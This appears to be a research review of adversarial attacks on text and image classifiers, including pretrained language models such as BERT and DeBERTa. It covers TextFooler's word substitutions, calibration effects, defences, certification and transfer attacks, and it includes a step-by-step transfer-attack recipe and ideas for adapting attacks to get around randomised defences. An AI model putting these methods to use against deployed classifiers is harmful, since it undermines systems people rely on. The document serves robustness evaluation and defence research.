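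TextFooler tends to replace words with much rarer ones. Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in the classifier's training texts. On AG News, the words TextFooler removed had a median count of 736, and the words it put in had a median of 18. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. These rare words can make the text look strange, and they may also help the attack, because the classifier has had little chance to learn what they imply about the label.

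### Where the unsuitable words come from

Very few of the neighbouring words TextFooler considers are real synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took the words TextFooler had replaced in AG News items, looked up each word's 30 nearest neighbours, and sorted these neighbours with WordNet.

| Kind of candidate | Average number out of 30 |
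|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Opposite | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

An average of 0.22 means that at least 78% of the replaced words had no synonym in the right sense on the list. The candidates for "team" in a report about a private space flight included "squad" and "group", but also "appliance", "computers" and "chore". TextFooler changed the headline's "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

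WordNet is a strict standard, since some words it does not list as synonyms may still be acceptable in a particular sentence. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the 27 candidates in the last row. In Hauser and colleagues' study, human readers accepted 24% of TextFooler's final choices, far more than the 0.7% of candidates that WordNet lists as synonyms. The automatic checks presumably also remove some of the worst words before TextFooler picks a replacement.

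Choosing replacements from a dictionary instead of by word vectors does not ensure that they keep the meaning. Of 26,600 replacements that PWWS took from WordNet's lists, 75.4% were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be an acceptable replacement for "recommend", but WordNet also lists "urge", which is a synonym for a different sense of the word.

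### Why the automatic checks let them through

TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity are looser than they appear. The paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack sets it to 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, this is because an analysis of Jin and colleagues' released program, along with some test results, showed that the program used 0.5.

The limit for sentences has an odder history. Angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle in radians between the vectors for the two sentences. According to TextAttack's code, the original program left out the division by π and required

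1 − θ ≥ 0.5

so θ could be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack does divide by π, so it needs a minimum of 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.841, to enforce the same limit. Hauser and colleagues express it as a cosine, cos(0.5) = 0.878. The numbers 0.5, 0.841 and 0.878 therefore all describe the same angle. The mistake actually made the check stricter. With the division included, a minimum of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees.

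A more serious weakness is that each version is compared with the previous one, not the original, so small changes can add up. If each step may turn the sentence vector by 0.5 radians, two steps can turn it by 1.0 and three by 1.5, so its cosine with the original could fall to 0.54 and then 0.07. Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of this drift by attacking BERT with three versions of the sentence check.

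| Sentence check | Success rate on AG News | Success rate on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |

TextFooler's similarity check, in its usual form, hardly restricts the attack. Comparing the modified text with the original instead, at the same threshold, removes most of the successful attacks on AG News and nearly half of those on Yelp.

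Better thresholds would not be enough, because the similarity scores separate good replacements from bad ones poorly. Chiang and Lee tested how well word similarity distinguishes synonyms in the right sense from other kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result was 0.98 for opposites, which counter-fitting was designed to separate from synonyms, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so "recommends" tends to be rated more similar to "recommend" than a true synonym is.

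The sentence encoder was even less sensitive. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites, sentence similarity fell by about as much as when they used synonyms. When they used common words chosen at random, it still stayed above roughly 0.80. The encoder gives similar vectors to sentences that share most of their words, and people also tend to call such sentences "similar".

### What stricter limits do to the attack

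Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set new similarity limits. They asked workers about pairs of words and found that people generally accepted a replacement only when the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. They then generated examples at five sentence-similarity thresholds and chose 0.98, the point at which people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. That threshold is not directly comparable with 0.878 because it is for a different sentence encoder. They also used LanguageTool to reject examples with new grammatical errors, and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted.

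| Dataset | TextFooler's success rate | TFAdjusted's success rate | Meaning kept, TextFooler (1 to 5) | Meaning kept, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Workers were also less accurate at telling the new examples from real reviews (58.8%, down from 69.2%). The limit on word similarity reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on IMDB from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing the sentence check raised it to 45.0% and removing the grammar checker to 15.0%.

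The choice of requirement therefore changes the conclusion about BERT. Suppose BERT classifies 90.9% of IMDB reviews correctly before the attack, as in Jin and colleagues' test. At its reported success rate, TextFooler would reduce accuracy to about 14%. If as many as 8% of its successes changed the review's correct label, the most that fits the survey of 378 readers, not counting them would put accuracy at about 20%. TFAdjusted would leave it at 78%. A tester who requires only that the correct label stay the same would call BERT fragile, while one who also requires the meaning to stay the same could call it fairly robust, as Morris and colleagues do.

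But the 78% is only an upper bound on BERT's accuracy against replacements that keep the meaning. Hauser and colleagues object that readers also accepted many replacements with similarities below the new limits, which TFAdjusted never tries. Its success rate is low partly because it excludes these acceptable replacements along with the bad ones. With Hauser and colleagues' own intermediate limits, 0.8 for word similarity and 0.90 for sentence similarity to the original, the attack had success rates of 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

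TFAdjusted's examples are also less grammatical than they seem. Its strict similarity limits favour other forms of the same word, which have very high similarity scores, and LanguageTool often misses the resulting errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence. In one news item, TFAdjusted changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

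Loose limits also explain TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often on film reviews, at 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's real advantage is speed, since the genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

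### Errors that survive the stricter tests

Some of the classifier's mistakes are real by any standard. When TFAdjusted made "film" plural in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, though any reader would still find the sentence negative. Wrong verb forms are also fair evidence against the classifier if the question is whether the correct label stays the same, because a news item about an oil market keeps its topic when "market" becomes "marketed".

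Many apparent classifier errors may still be failures of the similarity check. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives the example of an attack that changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The sentence encoder gave the pair a similarity of 0.93, high enough to pass, so the attack would have counted the classifier's correct response to the changed meaning as an error.

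To find out how common this is, Morris attacked the encoder directly, replacing at least three words with their opposites while trying to keep the similarity above the limit. At any given limit, this attack succeeded less than half as often as an ordinary attack on the classifiers. Morris concludes that most adversarial examples are probably real classifier errors. But the ordinary attack took its synonyms from WordNet and nobody checked them, which weakens the comparison. Chiang and Lee's later results for PWWS suggest that many of these synonyms had the wrong sense.

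Stronger evidence comes from attacks that replace only one word. The method in *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) first changes a few words of a film review to make a similar, natural sentence, which need not mean the same as the original. It then checks whether replacing one word in the new sentence with a synonym, such as "film" with "movie", changes the classifier's answer. For 98.7% of 872 test sentences, the search found a nearby sentence where one synonym changed BERT's answer, after changing 1.4 words on average.

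Three annotators then judged 100 of the successful attacks. Their sentiment labels matched the original labels for 71% of the altered sentences, compared with 85% of the unaltered ones. Even if 29% of BERT's apparent errors were invalid, synonym replacement would still cause real errors for about 70% of the test sentences. This does not mean that BERT fails on 70% of ordinary reviews, because the search can try many variants of a sentence until one fails. But unsuitable synonyms cannot explain all the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues' attacks found.

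### Can language models write and judge better replacements?

TextFooler's source of synonyms is poor, but its search could use a better one. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) still ranks words by importance and then replaces them, but uses a large language model to improve the replacements. Both human judges and GPT-4 rated the results well above those of earlier attacks. Such an attack still has to require the same meaning as well as fluent text. BAE also used a language model, and its replacements fitted the context but often reversed the sentiment.

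Language models may also make it practical to check every example instead of a sample of 100. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) gave models and human experts the same instructions for rating stories and sentences altered by attacks. The models gave higher ratings to the texts that the experts also rated higher. Chiang and Lee chose experts over the Mechanical Turk workers that Morris's and Hauser's teams had used because earlier research had found that these workers, unlike English teachers, could not tell human stories from those of GPT-2, an early language model.

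Agreement was much weaker on individual stories. The rank correlation between the teachers' ratings and those of text-davinci-003, one of the stronger models, was between 0.12 and 0.43, depending on the question. A model with that level of agreement can help compare two attacks over hundreds of examples, but it isn't reliable enough for checking whether a single example is valid. Current models are far more capable than those in the 2023 test, so a new comparison with human readers could find closer agreement.

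## Can a text classifier resist TextFooler without being robust?

A classifier can resist TextFooler without being robust, because TextFooler chooses its word replacements by measuring small changes in the classifier's confidence. If that confidence hardly ever changes, the search can fail even though the classifier still makes mistakes on altered texts. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect by multiplying a trained model's logits by a positive constant. The model's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although this rescaling cannot change its prediction for any text.

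### How overconfidence hides the important words

Dividing the logits by a constant called the temperature, T, before applying softmax makes the probabilities more or less extreme. With l_c standing for the logit of class c, the probability of that class is

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The usual temperature is 1. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits and pushes the largest probability towards 1, while a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. A model is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, for example if it is 99.9% confident on average but only 89% accurate.

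The table uses invented scores to show how a low temperature disrupts TextFooler. It gives the model's score for the correct label, "negative", at two temperatures for the review that begins "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations". The gap is the "negative" logit minus the "positive" logit.

| Word deleted | Score at T = 1 | Gap between logits | Score at T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
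| none | 0.96 | 3.18 | 1 |
| contrived | 0.42 | −0.32 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| situations | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 |
| totally | 0.85 | 1.73 | 1 |
| estranged | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1 |
| characters | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 |

At T = 0.01, deleting "contrived" still changes the label, but the other words all tie with an importance of zero. TextFooler also keeps only replacements that lower the score. At T = 1, "engineered" lowered the score to 0.74, so TextFooler kept it and went on to the next word. At T = 0.01, the score stays at 1, so TextFooler discards "engineered". Unless a single replacement changes the label by itself, the attack ends with the original text. The search never reaches the version with all three replacements, which would still fool the model.

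With two classes, this failure comes entirely from rounding. The correct label's probability depends only on the gap between the two logits and rises with it at every temperature, so exact arithmetic would rank the words and candidates as before. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the probability rounds to exactly 1 when the scaled gap is above about 17. Rounding similarly stops PGD on image models with very large logits.

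Raina and colleagues measured the disruption on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of film-review sentences also called MR. They ranked the words of each review by TextFooler's importance score, once with the ordinary model and once with the overconfident version. The average rank correlation between the two was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

### Recalibrating the model

A tester who can read the logits can undo the effect. The tester finds the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a set of labelled texts, runs TextFooler on a copy of the model rescaled with that temperature, and then gives the altered texts to the original model. Any text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always assign the same label.

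Raina and colleagues applied this procedure to several versions of DeBERTa, a pretrained language model newer than BERT.

| Version of DeBERTa | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The same, logits scaled up | 89.0% | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| The same, logits scaled down | 89.0% | 50.00% | 21.0% | 21.9% |
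| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| DDi adversarial training | 87.9% | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD training with gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Recalibration removed the whole gain in the second row. It did not help with the underconfident model in the third row because it failed to find a suitable temperature. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which another attack, DeepWordBug, was most effective on validation texts. At that temperature, TextFooler reduced the model's accuracy to 17.8%.

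The models in the last three rows became overconfident during training, without anyone rescaling their logits. Their training included gradient normalisation, which divides each gradient by its length before updating the model. This is plausibly because batches the model already classifies correctly then have as much influence as batches it gets wrong, so they keep raising its confidence. Raina and colleagues first noticed the problem in DDi, the training method that Latorre and colleagues had derived from their corrected reading of Danskin's theorem. When Raina and colleagues instead shortened only unusually long gradients, the model's average confidence fell back to 97.2%.

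The apparent gain in robustness depends on the dataset and the attack. On AG News, scaling up the logits raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8%. On Rotten Tomatoes, it raised accuracy under BAE only from 31.4% to 37.7%.

A high temperature during *training* seems to have a more lasting effect. The model compensates by learning logits that are further apart, which may make its answers harder to change. When Raina and colleagues trained with T = 200, accuracy under TextFooler after recalibration rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy fell by one point. Defensive distillation also used a high training temperature, and its apparent robustness disappeared under better attacks. Although the 26.8% was measured after recalibration, it is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

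### How much does a better search find?

TextFooler can also miss adversarial examples on a well-calibrated model because its search is greedy. When Morris and colleagues compared search methods under equal constraints, genetic search had an attack success rate of 95.0%, against 91.1% for greedy search. For a model with 86% clean accuracy, this difference would reduce the upper bound on robust accuracy from 7.7% to 4.3%. Genetic search also changed slightly fewer words, 17.2% against 18.9%.

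The genetic search needed an average of 3,226 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler. Under the stricter limits of TFAdjusted, the averages were 4,432 and 27. An attacker with unlimited queries would do better with the genetic search, but one limited to 100 would probably do better with TextFooler, because the genetic search uses 60 queries to score its first set of altered texts.

A fair comparison of search methods needs the same constraints and the same query limit. Morris and colleagues asked researchers to separate new search methods from new constraints, but recent work still mixes them. For example, Singh and colleagues compared their 2026 genetic attack with BAE and A2T, which uses gradients to rank words.

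| Attack on BERT, film reviews | Accuracy left | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | – | – |
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| Genetic attack | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

The genetic attack doesn't restrict part of speech or similarity of meaning, whereas BAE requires a high sentence-similarity score. The genetic attack also uses more than twice as many queries. The result is a valid upper bound on accuracy under the genetic attack's looser rules, but it doesn't show that genetic search is better than the other two methods. Running BAE's search and the genetic search with the same candidates, constraints and number of queries would show which of those two is better.

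### Does adversarial training help?

There is mixed evidence that training on TextFooler's examples makes a classifier more robust. In an experiment they called preliminary, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on its training texts, added the successful examples with their original labels, and trained a new model on the enlarged set. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on the reviews.

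Morris and colleagues repeated Jin and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, with five training runs for each version of the data. They added 7,382 TextFooler examples to one version and 825 TFAdjusted examples to another, and found no significant change in robustness from either. Results varied considerably between runs and even between epochs of the same run. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to get a more robust one. The choice of test texts is unlikely to explain the original 7.2-point gain, because its standard error on 1,000 texts is about 1.6 points, but that figure leaves out the variation between training runs.

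Hauser and colleagues got opposite results on two datasets. They also tested a method that needs less computation because it makes random replacements instead of running an attack. During training, it uses gradients to find the most important words, up to 40% of each text, replaces them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors, and adds the altered text to the batch. The random selection favours less similar neighbours because attacks do too.

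| Training method for BERT | TextFooler's success on AG News | On Yelp | Training time on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 90.5% | 19 minutes |
| TextFooler examples added once | 56.2% | 95.1% | 45 hours |
| New adversarial examples made during training | 34.5% | 59.5% | 160 hours |
| Random replacements | 52.4% | 29.8% | 5.5 hours |

Training on TextFooler's examples helped on AG News but not on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suggest that Yelp reviews are easier to attack, so the examples differ less from the originals and the model learns less from them. Random replacements reduced the attack's success on both datasets and took far less time, but TextFooler still succeeded on more than half of the AG News items. The comparison with the third row is not quite fair on Yelp, because training for that row stopped before it converged.

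Training a classifier against one attack may also protect it much better against that attack than against others. In Raina and colleagues' tests, adding DeepWordBug's misspelled texts to the training data raised DeBERTa's accuracy under DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%, but under TextFooler only from 17.8% to 22.4%. Recalibration barely changed these figures, so overconfidence does not explain the gains.

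### Defences tested on old examples

Hauser and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate to 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp by adding a vote to the model trained with random replacements. Their system makes eight versions of each text. In each version, random neighbours replace 40% of the words that are not on a list of common function words. The system adds up the logits for the eight versions and chooses the label with the highest total. Clean accuracy falls by less than one point compared with ordinary training.

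Hauser and colleagues did not adapt TextFooler to this defence. They ran the attack on the model without the vote and then gave the successful examples to the complete system. More than nine in ten of the AG News examples no longer worked, but they had been only just strong enough to fool the model without the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real black-box attacker would query the complete system, but they expect such an attack to remain difficult because the random versions would make it harder to find the right words.

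That expectation may be correct, but the experiment does not test it. Random resizing and padding also seemed to protect image classifiers, until an attack that accounted for the randomness reduced one such defence's accuracy to zero. For text, an adapted attack could submit each candidate to the full system several times and average the results. It could also look for words whose neighbours mostly favour the wrong label, because the defence draws its random replacements from those neighbours.

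Hauser and colleagues also always set the defence's similarity threshold to match the attack's, so the training and the vote draw on the same kind of replacements as the attack. The defence might not have this advantage in practice. Until someone attacks the complete system, the safer figure for AG News is the attack's 52.4% success rate against the model without the vote, which leaves about 45% of all texts correctly classified.

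The same question applies to Zhu and colleagues' detector of altered texts. They assume an attacker who can query the classifier but does not adapt to the detector. The detector finds suspicious words with a public pretrained network, without further training. An attacker could run the same network and avoid the replacements it flags, so tests on existing attacks apply only to attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

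### Certified robustness to word replacements

A certified method avoids this dependence on the attack by proving that the label stays the same for every permitted combination of replacements. In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) propose such a method for two older kinds of text classifier, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which read a text word by word. Each word may stay the same or change to one of its eight nearest neighbours in the GloVe vectors, if that neighbour is within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A 20-word review can therefore have up to 9²⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁹.

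Let F be an output of the network and δ the change that the replacements make to its input vectors. The method calculates a limit Mⱼ on the slope of F for each input number j, and a limit Cⱼₖ on its curvature, the rate at which those slopes change. The output can then change by at most

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Cⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

Suppose F, the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score, is 1.2. The replacements change two input numbers by 0.3 and 0.2, the slope limits are 2 and 1, and every curvature limit is 0.5. The slope terms add up to 0.8 and the curvature terms to about 0.06, so F can fall by at most about 0.86. It stays above zero, and the label cannot change.

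The curvature part does not make this guarantee tighter. Mⱼ limits the slope everywhere in the permitted range, so the first sum alone bounds the change if that range includes every point between x and x + δ. Limiting curvature can still help in training, where Bouri and colleagues add both sets of limits to the loss as penalties. For the LSTM, they calculate the curvature limits only for the last step in each reading direction, so these limits alone do not show how a change to an early word affects the final answer.

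Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, under PSO, an attack that searches with a population of altered texts. They call this figure "certified robust accuracy", but it is not a proven lower bound, and it counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Multiplying it by clean accuracy gives an estimate for all texts. The last column compares this estimate with that for GBM, an earlier method that limits only the slopes.

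| Network and data | Method | Clean accuracy | Still correct under PSO | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, Yahoo | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| LSTM, Yahoo | GBM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 50% |
| LSTM, Yahoo | S-GBT | 66.4% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Convolutional, IMDB | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76% |
| Convolutional, IMDB | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |
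| LSTM, IMDB | GBM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 76% |
| LSTM, IMDB | S-GBT | 88.4% | 92.4% | 82% |

Measured over all texts, the reported gain of 23.4 points on Yahoo falls to about eight points. The convolutional network on IMDB does slightly worse than with GBM because it loses almost 11 points of clean accuracy.

Even a valid certificate for these synonym sets would not cover TextFooler, which considers up to 50 neighbours for each word. If the vectors have length 1, as counter-fitted vectors typically do, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875, well above TextFooler's published minimum of 0.7. The narrower sets probably preserve meaning better, but the proof would not extend to reasonable replacements outside them.

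The method is also hard to apply to other networks. Bouri and colleagues note that the curvature of a convolutional network with ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so their penalty has nothing to reduce. The interval method used for images can also certify text classifiers, but in 2021 Hauser and colleagues observed that it did not yet scale to large models and datasets.

### Models that return only a label

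A large language model used as a classifier may write only "positive" or "negative", without giving a probability. This has the same effect on TextFooler as lowering the temperature towards zero. A failed attack is then very weak evidence of robustness, and the tester cannot recalibrate the model without its logits. Rounded probabilities can cause the same problem. If a service reports four decimal places, every probability above 0.99995 appears as 1.0000.

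Raina and colleagues did not test whether large language models show the same illusion of robustness. They left them out partly because smaller, specially trained classifiers did as well or better on clean texts. DeBERTa scored 89.0% on film reviews, while Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 86.5% with no examples in its prompt and 88.9% with five. Current models are far more capable, but high accuracy on clean texts would not show how well they withstand word replacements.

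If the tester has the model's parameters, the simplest solution is to run TextFooler on the probabilities the model assigns to the possible label words. Without the parameters, a tester could estimate a probability by asking for the answer many times with random sampling turned on. Distinguishing a probability of 0.90 from one of 0.85 by two standard errors takes about 350 answers for each version of the text. TextFooler averaged 166 queries per film review against BERT, so at that rate a single sentence would need about 58,000 answers.

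Other attacks need only the label, including two from 2022, TextHoaxer and TextHacker, that Singh and colleagues list in their review of earlier work. These suit a label-only service better than TextFooler does, but their results are comparable with TextFooler's only under the same constraints and query limit. A service may also block a tester who sends many similar queries. Raina and colleagues point out that ordinary recalibration is less conspicuous because it needs only the model's predictions on unaltered texts, but it still requires a service that returns scores.

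## Do adversarial examples made on one model fool another?

Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another, which researchers call transferability. The success rate ranges from nearly zero to 100%, depending on the attack and the two models. Transfer matters because FGSM and PGD need a model's gradients, which an outsider usually cannot compute. An attacker can instead compute gradients on a different model and hope that the altered images also fool the target.

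### How a transfer attack works

1. Collect data similar to the target's training data, or download a model that someone else has already trained.
2. Train a substitute model (also called a surrogate) on the data, or adapt the downloaded one.
3. Run a white-box attack such as FGSM or PGD on the substitute.
4. Send the altered inputs to the target.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) notes that attacks that query the target are more powerful than transfer attacks, but transfer attacks cost less and are harder to notice because they need no information from the target.

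The method also works on models without useful gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used it against random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. One tree distinguished handwritten 8s from 9s partly by checking whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, about seven of the 256 brightness levels, and the tree's output changed.

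### Results depend on the pair of models

Mądry and colleagues measured transfer between copies of their wide CIFAR-10 network. They trained one version on clean images, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples, then trained a second copy of each from different random parameters. The table shows each network's accuracy under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, run either on the network itself or on a separately trained copy.

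| Target's training images | Clean | Direct attack | From a copy trained on clean images | From a copy trained on FGSM examples | From a copy trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 95.2% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 79.7% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 64.2% |

The network trained on PGD examples kept 50.0% accuracy when attacked directly, 64.2% on images made with a second network trained the same way, and 86.0% on images made with an ordinary network, which is barely below its accuracy on clean images. All three attacks took seven steps. The usual figure for a direct attack on this network, 45.8%, comes from a 20-step attack, so comparing it with the other two would be unfair.

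In the first row, images made on the twin fooled the network more often than images from the direct attack. Both attacks had the same budget, so the direct attack must have missed some adversarial examples. One possible reason is that the network was so confident on some images that its gradient rounded to zero, while the twin still had a usable gradient.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports tests on defended CIFAR-10 models, some of them based on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Examples made on a convolutional network defended by random image changes left the transformer-based defences with at least 82.5% accuracy, while examples made on a large transformer left versions of the convolutional defence with 52%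 to 56%. Between two defences that both used transformers, accuracy fell as low as 21.7%.

### Transfer between text classifiers

Jin and colleagues took the TextFooler examples that had fooled one model and tested them on two others. InferSent and ESIM are older networks for comparing sentences.

| Dataset | Texts made on | Accuracy of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | LSTM 84.9%, BERT 90.2% |
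| IMDB | LSTM | Convolutional network 74.9%, BERT 87.9% |
| IMDB | BERT | Convolutional network 84.1%, LSTM 85.1% |
| SNLI | InferSent | ESIM 62.7%, BERT 67.7% |
| SNLI | ESIM | InferSent 49.4%, BERT 59.3% |
| SNLI | BERT | InferSent 58.2%, ESIM 54.6% |

Attacking BERT directly with TextFooler reduced its accuracy on IMDB to 13.6%, but its accuracy on texts made to fool the convolutional network was 90.2%, close to its accuracy on ordinary reviews. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the source model often misclassifies the resulting text by only a small margin. A slightly different model can therefore still classify it correctly.

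Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, but some of the models' apparent errors may be correct, because TextFooler's word replacements change the right answer more often in SNLI than in film reviews.

Jin and colleagues also say that texts made on the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best. Their table supports this for only one of the four other models, ESIM. On IMDB, for example, the convolutional network made more errors on texts from the LSTM than on texts from BERT.

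### Similar linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with the same linearity hypothesis that led to FGSM. If adversarial examples fill broad regions of the input space, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly the same way as the target model's gradient. They also suggested that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, which would explain why different models often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

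"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test in which adversarial digits made on a maxout network were given to two simpler classifiers. The softmax classifier is linear, while the RBF network responds only to inputs near stored patterns and is much less linear. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

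The difference fits the hypothesis, but even 54.3% agreement is far above the 11% expected if two models picked at random among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network is partly linear too. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so most classifiers would mistake a distorted 4 for a 9.

There are also objections to the hypothesis itself. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2021) cites work by Tanay and Griffin, who built a linear classifier without adversarial examples and found that a larger number of inputs does not necessarily make the problem worse. Barati and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how networks converge during training, but concede that it cannot explain transfer between different network designs.

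### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues derived a measure of how well an attack should transfer. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the substitute's loss on the same image. For a budget ε on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the best small step against the substitute is ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖. The target's loss then rises by about

ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖ cos(ĝ, g)

A direct attack would raise the target's loss by ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. A transferred attack raises the loss by this amount multiplied by the cosine similarity of the target's and substitute's gradients, so it has no effect if the gradients are at right angles. A target with small gradients is hard to attack from any substitute because ‖g‖ is small.

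With an L-infinity budget, the result depends on whether the two models' gradients have the same sign at the pixels that affect the target's loss most. In the earlier three-pixel example, the target's gradient was (0.2, −0.01, 0.5), and a direct FGSM attack with a budget of 0.03 raised the loss by about 0.0213. If the substitute's gradient has the wrong sign only at the second pixel, the transferred attack still raises the target's loss by 0.0207, but if the sign is wrong only at the third pixel, the attack lowers the loss by 0.0087.

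Demontis and colleagues tested their measure on classifiers of handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 digits for the targets and the substitutes. Pairs with better aligned gradients had more similar perturbations, and the transferred attack came closer to matching the direct one's effect. Substitutes trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps, where the attack could add features to an app but not remove any.

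These were small models choosing between two classes, but Mądry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in larger digit classifiers. The gradients of two networks trained on clean images were somewhat correlated. Training on FGSM examples greatly reduced that correlation, and transferred examples then caused fewer errors. Gradient alignment is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack, because measuring it requires the target model's gradients.

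### Shared non-robust features

Why should separately trained networks have similar gradients in the first place? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that they learn the same fragile patterns from the data. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is *robust* if the average

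E[ min y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ ]

is also positive. Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.3 on clean photographs of cats and dogs, but an attacker can lower it to −0.2. The texture helps to classify ordinary photographs, and the attacker can make it point to the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust. If two models both rely on the texture, a perturbation that reverses it will fool both.

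Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture that people still saw as a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified unaltered, normally labelled test images well. Since the visible objects in the training images did not match their labels, the network must have learned useful patterns from the perturbations.

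This fits the CIFAR-10 table. A network trained on PGD examples relies less on non-robust features, so it is barely affected by perturbations that fool an ordinary network by reversing those features.

The explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) notes that Ilyas and colleagues attribute vulnerability entirely to the data and its features. But transfer between the same two networks can vary greatly with the attack, which the data alone cannot explain.

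### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse
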